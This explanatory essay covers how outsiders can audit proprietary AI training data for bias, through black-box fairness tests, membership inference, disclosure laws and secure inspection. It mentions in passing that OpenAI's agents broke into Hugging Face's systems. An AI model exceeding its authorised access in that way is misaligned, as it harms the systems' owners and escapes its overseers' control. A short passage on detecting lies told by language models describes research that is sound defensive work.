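Replicas may also inherit bias from closed data. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes how the team used CLIP to filter image-caption pairs. CLIP converts an image and its caption into two lists of numbers, and the team dropped every pair whose lists had a similarity below 0.3. But CLIP had learned from OpenAI's unreleased data. If those data contained few Nigerian weddings, CLIP might have matched pictures of them poorly with their captions, and the filter would then have removed a larger share of them than of pictures of weddings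 elsewhere.

Newer replicas involve much heavier filtering. The AI company Jasper offers MONET, an open dataset for training image generators, because commercial developers keep their training data secret. Jasper started with 2.9 billion web addresses and kept 104.9 million images, or about 3.6 percent. OpenAI's filters removed about 5 percent of the images and still changed the balance between men and women, so a process that discards 96 percent could change it much more. Anyone can count what remains in MONET, but an auditor would also need the images Jasper discarded to find out whom the filters removed.

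People who build replicas also take on risks that companies with closed datasets avoid. LAION had to take LAION-5B offline and clean it in public, but no outsider could have forced Google to do the same with JFT.

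## What can outsiders learn by testing the model instead?

A company can keep its data secret and still let the public use the model, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 2. Anyone who can use the model can also run a black-box audit of it.

### Measuring the fairness gap

An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model treats women and men alike can send it pairs of applications that differ only in sex, as in the earlier example, or a realistic sample of applications from each sex. If the model marks down part-time workers, it may reject far more women than men, because women more often work part-time. But the paired test will find no difference, since both applications in a pair give the same working hours. Realistic samples reveal the gap, but they also reflect differences in factors such as existing debts, which a lender may have good reason to consider.

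To compare realistic samples, let *f*(*x*) be the model's decision on application *x*, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and let *A* be 1 for women and 0 for men. The fairness gap is

Δ = | E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 0] |,

where E stands for the average over everyone in the group. If the model approves 62 percent of women and 70 percent of men, the gap is 0.08, or eight percentage points. The averages depend on who applies as well as on the model, so an auditor who tests a lender with students' applications has measured the gap among students.

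She can't test every possible applicant, so she estimates the gap from *n* queries per group. If the approval rates in her samples are *p*₁ and *p*₀, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n* ).

The margin is widest when both rates are 0.5, and it then equals 1.96 × √(0.5/*n*). For a margin of five percentage points, *n* must be about 770.

| Margin of error, worst case | Queries per group | Total for 2 groups | Total for 20 groups |
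|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 190 | 380 | 3,800 |
| ±5 points | 770 | 1,540 | 15,400 |
| ±2 points | 4,800 | 9,600 | 96,000 |
| ±1 point | 19,200 | 38,400 | 384,000 |

An auditor can easily end up with 20 groups to compare, for example by combining two sexes with ten ethnic groups. Those groups make 190 pairs. Even if the model treated every group alike, she should expect nine or ten pairs to show a gap outside the margin of error by chance. To be 95 percent sure that all 190 gaps are measured to within five percentage points, she would need about 2,700 queries per group, or more than 53,000 in all. A lender's model could answer that many queries in minutes, if the lender allowed it.

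Chatbots and image generators take more work to test because the auditor must first turn each output into a number. If she asks for pictures of surgeons, somebody has to decide which ones show women, so she faces the same labelling problems as someone auditing a dataset.

### More queries or more access?

Companies resist giving auditors access to a model's internals, so it matters how much that access would help. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by varying an auditor's access, number of queries and computing power together. They trained 1,650 small classifiers, each on 5,000 made-up examples. Each example had five numbers, one of which showed which of two groups it belonged to. To get a wide range of fairness gaps, they rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalized others for it.

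The auditor in this experiment was another neural network, called a probe, which estimated the gap from a batch of queries and a classifier's responses. The researchers trained the probe on 1,155 classifiers whose gaps they had already measured, then tested it on 253 new ones. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only each classifier's yes-or-no decisions. Higher levels added the raw score behind each decision, and then the classifier's internal calculations, layer by layer.

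| What the auditor got more of | Range tested | Fall in the average error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per estimate | 4 to 100 | 0.04 to 0.10, for probes with at least 10,000 parameters |
| Computing power (size of the probe) | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Access to the classifier | Decisions only, up to all internal layers | 0.01 to 0.03 |

An error of 0.04 is four percentage points, so more queries made a real difference, while more access made little. This is because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate it. This reasoning applies to a model of any size.

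The numbers may not carry over to large models. A language model accepts any text, and its gap may change with the wording of the question. No auditor of a commercial hiring system has a thousand similar systems with known gaps to train a probe on. Goyal and colleagues also chart the best of 64 runs at each setting, so a typical auditor would do somewhat worse. Most importantly for proprietary datasets, the study tested access to the model's internal calculations. The researchers leave access to training data for future work, so their results don't show that inspecting the data would add little.

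Access helped much more in detecting lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers measured success by the AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest reply (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). With 100 transcripts and one internal layer, the average AUC was 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 achieved with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the internal layers. But even with full access, the average was only 0.67 on kinds of lies that the detector had not trained on, compared with 0.99 on the kind it had trained on.

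### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. It calls for "white-box" access to the model's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access to information about its development, including the code, documentation and training data.

A model has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors must guess which ones matter. A system can also pass simple tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. And an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can't examine the parts of a system separately. When OpenAI made DALL·E 2's pictures of people more diverse without changing the training data, an outsider could have seen the new pictures but not which part of the system had produced the improvement.

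In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), the blogger mathbabe, a practising auditor, replies that an audit is meant to determine whether something is going wrong, not where. If a hospital's algorithm treats Black patients badly, the audit only has to show that, and the people who repair the system can find the faulty part. On this view, an auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a conflict of interest. The blogger also rejects the charge of guesswork, because these audits use historical records of how a system treated real people. That is a good answer for an auditor hired by the company or sent by a regulator, but an outsider with a public account seldom has those records and has to invent or collect test cases.

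Much of this dispute is between people asking different questions, some about a model's average behavior and others about its rare failures. Casper and colleagues point out that without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system will behave. Random sampling from a known population supplies the assumption an auditor needs to estimate an average, which is why 770 queries per group can be enough. It doesn't help much with rare failures. Suppose the lender's model refuses every woman who mentions a particular college, and one woman in 10,000 mentions it. A sample of 770 women has only about a 7 percent chance of including one of them, and the refusals would change the fairness gap by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, even though each refusal wrongs the woman who receives it.

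So Goyal and colleagues can be right that more access adds little to an estimate of the average gap, while Casper and colleagues are right that auditors need it to find rare failures and their causes. Training data are most useful for finding causes. An auditor who knows that a model learned from an unrepresentative group of people can test for biases they may have passed on, then search the data for the source of any she finds.

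Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should have at least black-box access, and that some audits need more. The great advantage of black-box access is that an auditor can test the actual system with new inputs instead of relying on the company's description.

### Cheaper audits across many groups

Researchers have looked for ways to audit models with fewer queries. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) consider a model that may treat any number of groups differently. They define a fairness violation as the largest gap between any two groups and keep the sign of each gap, so the audit report shows which group is at a disadvantage.

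The obvious method is to sample every group separately, as in the lender example. With *k* groups and a permitted error of ε, the number of queries grows in proportion to *k*/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many. Ajarra and Basu's program, ALeBi, starts with a family of models that might be behind the black box and chooses each query from the cases where the remaining candidates give different answers. Under their guarantee, the number of queries grows at most roughly in proportion to 1/ε, so halving the error at most about doubles the number needed. But the auditor has to know which family the model belongs to, which is a reasonable assumption for a simple credit-scoring formula and a much harder one to justify for a language model. She also needs more queries if the family is more varied.

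Each ALeBi query contains one person from every group, and the provider returns only the differences between the model's decisions. If the query pairs a woman with a man, the answer is +1, 0 or −1, and a 0 doesn't reveal whether the model approved both or refused both. Withholding the individual decisions makes the model harder to copy, which might persuade some companies to cooperate.

Ajarra and Basu tested the program on three standard datasets about criminal reoffending, credit and school students. After 1,000 queries, its estimates were generally much closer to the true gap than those from separate sampling. The program's advantage is smaller than this suggests, because a query about four groups covers four people. On the reoffending data, the error was about 0.00002. For the error to be that small, the "true gap" must be the gap among the people in the test records, who may not represent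 the people a real system is used to assess.

The program can also show where a gap is largest. In the reoffending data, the gap was larger for people who were not white and had several earlier arrests. This partly answers the complaint that black-box audits give little help with fixing a model, although Ajarra and Basu warn against treating such patterns as causes.

All these estimates depend on honest answers, but a provider may give misleading answers to an audit. Researchers such as Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) are building audits that resist this, in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*.

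### Can a test show what was in the training data?

A model's bias can't be read back into its data, but membership inference has a narrower aim, which is to recognize single items from the training data. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and it tends to give higher probabilities to text it has trained on. For a text *x* of *L* words or word fragments, the usual starting point is the average

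LL(*x*) = (1/*L*) Σ log *f*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *f* is the probability the model gives to each word after reading the ones before it. If the average is above some threshold, the tester guesses that the text was in the training data. The difficulty is that a model also finds clichés easy to predict, even in a document it has never seen.

The strongest methods allow for this by training other models for comparison, some with the text and some without it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on parts of C4, an open web dataset, and used 128 comparison models for each test. When the target model had trained on its data once, as is common for large language models, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, depending on the model's size. It was higher when a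 model trained on the same data repeatedly, rising from 0.62 to 0.74 for one small model when the researchers halved the data and trained on it twice. An outsider can't use this method on a commercial model without the company's data and enough money to train many copies.

Methods that need less computation once seemed to do better, with AUCs of around 0.8, but many of the tests were faulty. In one popular benchmark, the texts from the training data dated from before 2017 and the others from after 2023. A program could tell them apart by detecting mentions of recent events, without any information about the model's training. *Excess Separability* (2026) and *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) report that the methods did little or no better than guessing when both kinds of text came from the same source. A likely reason is that the models were trained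 on each document only about once, in a very large collection with many near-copies.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled test so far in *OLMo-Detect*. They used OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data is fully public, so they knew which texts the models had seen. They matched the seen and unseen texts by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. To check the match, they trained a program to separate the two sets from the words alone, and it did no better than chance. Of the 18 membership methods they tried, the best had an average AUC of 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the texts, the AUC of some methods moved by as much as 0.42, so a poorly designed test can make a weak method look excellent.

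That makes it hard to judge a claim about commercial models. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) tested three 2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that don't show users their word probabilities. They estimated these by repeatedly asking each model for the next word and comparing its answers with the real one. They report identifying an average of 42 percent of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the others. The detection rate was 22 percent for Anthropic's model and much higher for OpenAI's. The sample had only 120 texts of each kind, from a benchmark in the same series as those Shi and colleagues criticise for separating texts by date, so the result needs repeating on matched texts.

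Even if those rates are right, a positive result proves little about a single document. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 documents, of which 100 were in the training data. She would correctly flag 42 and wrongly flag 495, so only about 8 percent of the flagged documents would have been in the training data.

### From single items to whole datasets

It is easier to detect whether a model has seen a whole collection than a single text, because weak signals add up. Suppose a model's average score is a tenth of a standard deviation higher for texts it has seen than for similar texts it hasn't. An auditor could learn almost nothing from a single score. But if she averages 2,000 scores of each kind, the difference will be about three times its standard error, which is unlikely to be luck. Dataset inference relies on this effect. The auditor combines several membership scores for each item in a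 suspect dataset, does the same for a similar dataset that the model can't have seen, and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

She therefore needs a second dataset that closely resembles the first but that the model has not seen, and such datasets are hard to find. If the second dataset differs in style or subject, she may mistake that difference for evidence of training. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating the second dataset by machine. Another method, CoDeC, doesn't need a second dataset. It tests whether showing a model examples from a dataset helps it predict other examples from the same dataset, on the theory that they help less if the model has already trained on it.

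*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested all three methods on 25 models, using collections about the size of an ordinary test set. Only 201 of 335 results (60 percent) were correct. In one experiment with known training data, ordinary dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases. CoDeC was right in 16, because it answered "trained on" every time. The version of dataset inference that uses machine-written data was right in 12. Ordinary dataset inference did well there because it had a properly matched comparison set, and it raised false alarms in later experiments where the sets differed. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that such tests can't yet replace open records of where the data came from.

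Another recent method, *idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026), looks inside a text classifier for links between words and labels that are typical of a particular dataset. It outperformed several rival methods on average, but the auditor needs access to the classifier's internal workings and must train another classifier on the suspect dataset. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) has the owner add a hidden mark to a dataset before releasing it, so that an auditor can later detect the dataset's use through an ordinary chat interface. This could protect a newspaper's future articles, but it can't help with data that companies have already collected without marks.

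These methods suit some questions that ethics reviewers ask. If a conference suspects that authors trained a model on a withdrawn dataset, it can obtain an old copy and use it to test the model. Checking a proprietary dataset for bias is different, because the auditor has no copy and wants to know about the whole dataset.

### Why membership doesn't reveal balance

Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, come closest to measuring quantity. They estimate what share of a given collection a developer used, and report reliable results on large image generators. Suppose an auditor applies such a method to the photo-sharing company's image generator. She has 1,000 photographs of female surgeons and 1,000 of male surgeons, and finds that the company used 300 of each. Her result doesn't show whether the company's 40 million photographs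 are balanced, because the rest of them could include 5,000 female surgeons and 50,000 male ones, or the reverse, and her result would be the same.

She could estimate the balance only if her photographs were a fair sample of everything the company might have collected, she knew how many pictures of each kind there were to collect, and her method worked equally well for both groups. The last condition may not hold, since Shi and colleagues found that some kinds of text, especially collections of mathematics problems, were much easier to detect than others.

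Even perfect membership tests would miss some of the evidence. They can't recover the instructions that led annotators to label a dialect as rude. They also can't distinguish a photograph the company never collected from one its filter removed, because the model trained on neither.

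## What do disclosure laws and supervised access add?

An outsider can't recover a company's filters or its annotators' instructions by testing the model, but the company could describe both in a few pages. In August 2025, the European Union began requiring many developers to publish a description of their training data, and California followed in January 2026. Neither wrote its rules mainly to help people check for bias.

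### California's twelve topics

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), reproduced by Counsel Stack, required developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, to post documentation about their training data on their own websites by 1 January 2026. They must do so again before offering Californians a new or substantially modified system. The duty covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. Training "includes testing, validating, or fine tuning", according to the definition in ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*.

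The law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for models that anyone can download, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* A university laboratory that fine-tunes an image generator and puts it online may therefore have the same duty as Google. The law exempts three kinds of system: those used solely for security and integrity, those used solely to operate aircraft in the national airspace, and defence or national security systems available only to a federal entity. A lender's scoring model also falls outside the law, because it doesn't generate anything.

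The documentation must include a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* addresses them in five short paragraphs about all the company's systems together.

| Topic in the law | OpenAI's answer | What a reader learns about bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners | Public data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers | Nothing about whose work is missing, since OpenAI names no website, owner or country |
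| 2. How the data serve the system's purpose | They help it understand "human language and the world" | Nothing |
| 3. Number of data points | Trillions of tokens (small units such as word fragments) | Nothing, since a huge dataset can be as lopsided as a small one |
| 4. Types of data points, including types of labels | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content | Nothing about who appears in them or how annotators labelled them |
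| 5 and 6. Intellectual property; purchase or licence | Some data may be under copyright, and partners give access to some | Almost nothing |
| 7 and 8. Personal and aggregate consumer information | Some data may include both | That there are people in the data, but not which people |
| 9. Cleaning or other processing, and its purpose | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy, and steps to reduce personal information | That OpenAI processes the data, but not what it removes |
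| 10 and 11. Dates of collection and first use | Collected from about 2018 until now, first used in 2021 | Very little |
| 12. Synthetic data | Yes | That an older model's biases may have carried over, but not how strongly |

The ninth topic could be the most useful for finding bias, but it would not have exposed the loss of women's pictures from DALL·E 2's data. The law requires developers to disclose whether and why they cleaned the data, but not whose pictures or writing the cleaning removed, so OpenAI could have known about the loss and still given the answer in the table.

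It is unclear whether such a short summary satisfies the law. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected other developers to base their summaries on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, so vague summaries may become the standard if nobody challenges them. AB 2013 itself contains no penalties, but it might be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Popular AI and to *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, by Morrison Foerster lawyers Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026).

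### xAI's challenge

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the deadline. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* describes the company's case. xAI argued that AB 2013 would destroy its trade secrets and give competitors a roadmap, which would amount to taking its property. It also argued that the law violates its rights to free speech and due process, and it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop enforcement against the company while the case continued.

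Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's disclosure law on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his order. He found that the training-data summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech, which American courts protect less strongly than political speech. California would have to show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary. But he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since evidence might show that such summaries have little value. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI had relied on "generalizations and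 hypotheticals" about the industry.

xAI claimed that California wanted to expose "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases" and thereby influence Grok's answers. Bernal replied that the phrase came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that the law does not regulate a model's output. He wrote that some consumers might avoid a model because they think its data are politically slanted, but that they are entitled to do so. The law's neutrality helps California in court but makes the law less useful for finding bias. An auditor would learn far more if developers had to count the people in their datasets by sex and ethnicity, but the state might find it harder to defend that requirement as ordinary product information.

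xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It argued that Bernal had accepted that "consumer curiosity" was not a sufficient state interest but had then speculated that California might prove a better one later, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). The company also wants the court to apply a much stricter test and says that even a partial list of sources could help rivals decide what to collect.

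According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California replied that facts which help people choose between products are "classic commercial speech". The state says xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. It also argues that summaries help people work out where a system's biases might come from, but OpenAI's summary is poor evidence for this.

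Several groups filed briefs supporting California in July. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should be lenient with laws that give users accurate information about commercial products. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), the researchers argued that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, compared the summary to an ingredient label and stressed that developers don't have to hand over the datasets. The comparison fits the law's aims better than its results so far, because OpenAI's summary is much more general than an ingredient label.

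At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is fair because the twelve topics are only a minimum. Popular AI had found no decision as of 28 November. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling for either side would leave the constitutional claims undecided. Developers must comply in the meantime.

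### The European summaries

While its appeal was pending, xAI released *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) under a similar European rule. That release makes it harder to believe that a general summary would ruin the company, although the European form is more clearly defined than California's open-ended list.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content on an official template. The summary's stated purpose is to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, enforce their rights. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the duty began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market.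 An exhaustive search by Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries as of 12 January 2026, and many major providers had released updated models without one.

More have appeared since, including the seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) from OpenAI. It is more informative than the company's California summary. A reader learns that the text includes Common Crawl and that three earlier OpenAI models generated some of the synthetic data. But the template has no field for which groups of people appear in the data or how the data portray them. The fields closest to bias get general answers:

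- On languages, OpenAI reports "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages, without giving the share of any language.
- On images, it lists natural scenes, objects, people and diagrams.
- On the most relevant domain names, it lists kinds of website, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals", instead of names.
- On filtering, it mentions quality, safety, personal information and illegal content, but not how much material the filters removed.

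The two OpenAI summaries also give different start dates for data collection. In the California summary, OpenAI reports that it began collecting data in about 2018. In the European summary, the collection period for crawled data begins in March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. Both dates can be correct if OpenAI later acquired pages that somebody else had collected, but readers can't tell from the summaries whether it did.

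A common template should at least make companies easier to compare. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares summaries for 11 models from nine providers. Six are in the top band for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", which groups Grok 4.5 with a small open model from Hugging Face. The next band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion, so its largest dataset could be 10,000 times the size of its smallest. The questions about sources distinguish the companies better. xAI, Meta and OpenAI report using all six kinds of source on the form, while the image company Bria reports using only licensed images. Google answered only three of the six source questions. Maynard warns that all the figures are self-reported and unaudited.

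### Europe's duty to examine data for bias

Article 10 of the AI Act deals directly with bias in high-risk systems, including many that sort job applicants, score credit or mark exams. Providers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must then take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on.

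Providers carry out this examination themselves and don't have to publish the results. But under Article 74, the authorities that supervise the market can get full access to the datasets when they need it for their work, remotely if necessary. No conference has a comparable power. An inspector could ask how many women are in a hiring dataset and then repeat the count.

Article 10 also addresses the shortage of demographic data that Andrus and colleagues found in companies. In exceptional cases, it lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity, health or sexuality, to detect and correct bias. They may do this only when it is strictly necessary and alternatives such as synthetic or anonymised data would not work. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards.

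These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The same proposal would extend the permission to use sensitive data to AI systems and models that are not high-risk. This would help developers of image generators measure bias, but more companies would hold sensitive data.

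### New York City audits the outcome instead

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves training data aside. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates have needed an independent bias audit from within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two:

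impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no pass mark. An auditor may also leave a group out of the results if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

A job applicant can understand an impact ratio much more easily than a description of a dataset, and the employer can't satisfy the law with generalities. But the audit is compulsory only if the tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and the employer decides whether it does. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether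 the other employers broke the law, used no such tool or decided that theirs didn't count.

In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that New York City's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies under the city's disclosure law and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

### Inspecting the data in a secure room

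Disclosure laws mostly leave readers to trust the developer. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls part of this problem an enforcement gap. Nobody can tell from querying a model whether people consented to the use of their data or whether annotators were paid what a company reports. Shen and colleagues suggest that any check may have to start with a complaint from workers, customers or data vendors.

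They therefore distinguish descriptions of data from full or partial access to it. An outsider might be allowed to ask whether a particular document is in the dataset, to see a sample, or to see everything. With a sample, she has to establish both that the company trained on those items and that it didn't leave out others. Checking for omissions is much harder because she doesn't know what to look for.

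Copyright lawsuits have already led to inspections of training data. OpenAI let lawyers and experts for *The New York Times* and other newspapers search the data on computers it controlled. In November 2024, the newspapers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased the work stored on one of the computers, apparently by accident. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original file names and folders.

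An inspector also has to trust that the company has produced all the relevant files. In a copyright case against Meta, the company disclosed only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. The judge said it seemed "rather fanciful" that there were no others, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The judge could order Meta to search again, which a conference ethics reviewer could not do.

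A voluntary inspection has other limits, because the company sets the terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that they could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report. A bias inspection on similar terms could still be worthwhile if the agreed questions included whom the filters had removed, although six days would be very little time to label people by hand.

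### Answers without the data

The company can also let the examiner analyze the data without seeing it. She writes a program, the company runs it on the dataset, and she receives only the totals. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has tried this kind of software with LinkedIn and Dailymotion, though to study their recommendation systems rather than a model's training data.

Totals can still expose individuals. If an examiner asks how many surgeons from a small town appear in the photographs, and then how many surgeons who are not deaf, a difference of one reveals that the town has a deaf surgeon. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. If each person can change a count by at most one, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of

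√2 / ε,

where a smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.1, the noise is typically about 14. A count of 5,000 female surgeons would be wrong by about 0.3 percent, while a count of one deaf surgeon would be meaningless. Each further question reveals a little more, so the company must limit the total number of questions or add more noise.

The US Census Bureau protected its 2020 results with a version of differential privacy, so the method can work for a whole country. In a bias audit, however, it hides small groups, which are often the ones an auditor is most worried about. The auditor also has to trust that the company ran her program on the real dataset.

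### Proofs about training data

Cryptography could remove some of this need for trust. The company first publishes a hash of the dataset, which commits the company to those files. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker verify a statement about the files without seeing them. The statement could be that 48 percent of the faces have the label "woman", or that a given model was trained on these files and no others.

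Proofs about training take a great deal of computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) tested its method on an image classifier with 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Proving one training step on 16 images took about 15 minutes, although checking the proof took a fraction of a second. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take nearly three years.

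In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a method that takes less computation. The developer keeps a record of the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model, and a verifier repeats selected parts of the training to see whether the results match. The researchers tested the method on language models about the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. But the verifier has to see the data being checked, so a company would probably want this done in a secure room.

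Neither method can prove that the labels are right. If the company's software labels many women as men, the proof will confirm the wrong percentage. A commitment to the finished dataset does not show what the filters removed, unless the company also commits to the unfiltered collection.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have given some outsiders much closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay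 in publication.

Employee-like access could extend to training data, but these evaluators mainly study dangerous model behaviour and how models work internally. None appears to have a public mandate to examine a dataset for bias. If the company agreed, an evaluator already working there could run the comparison OpenAI once ran on DALL·E 2's captions, choosing for herself which words to compare.
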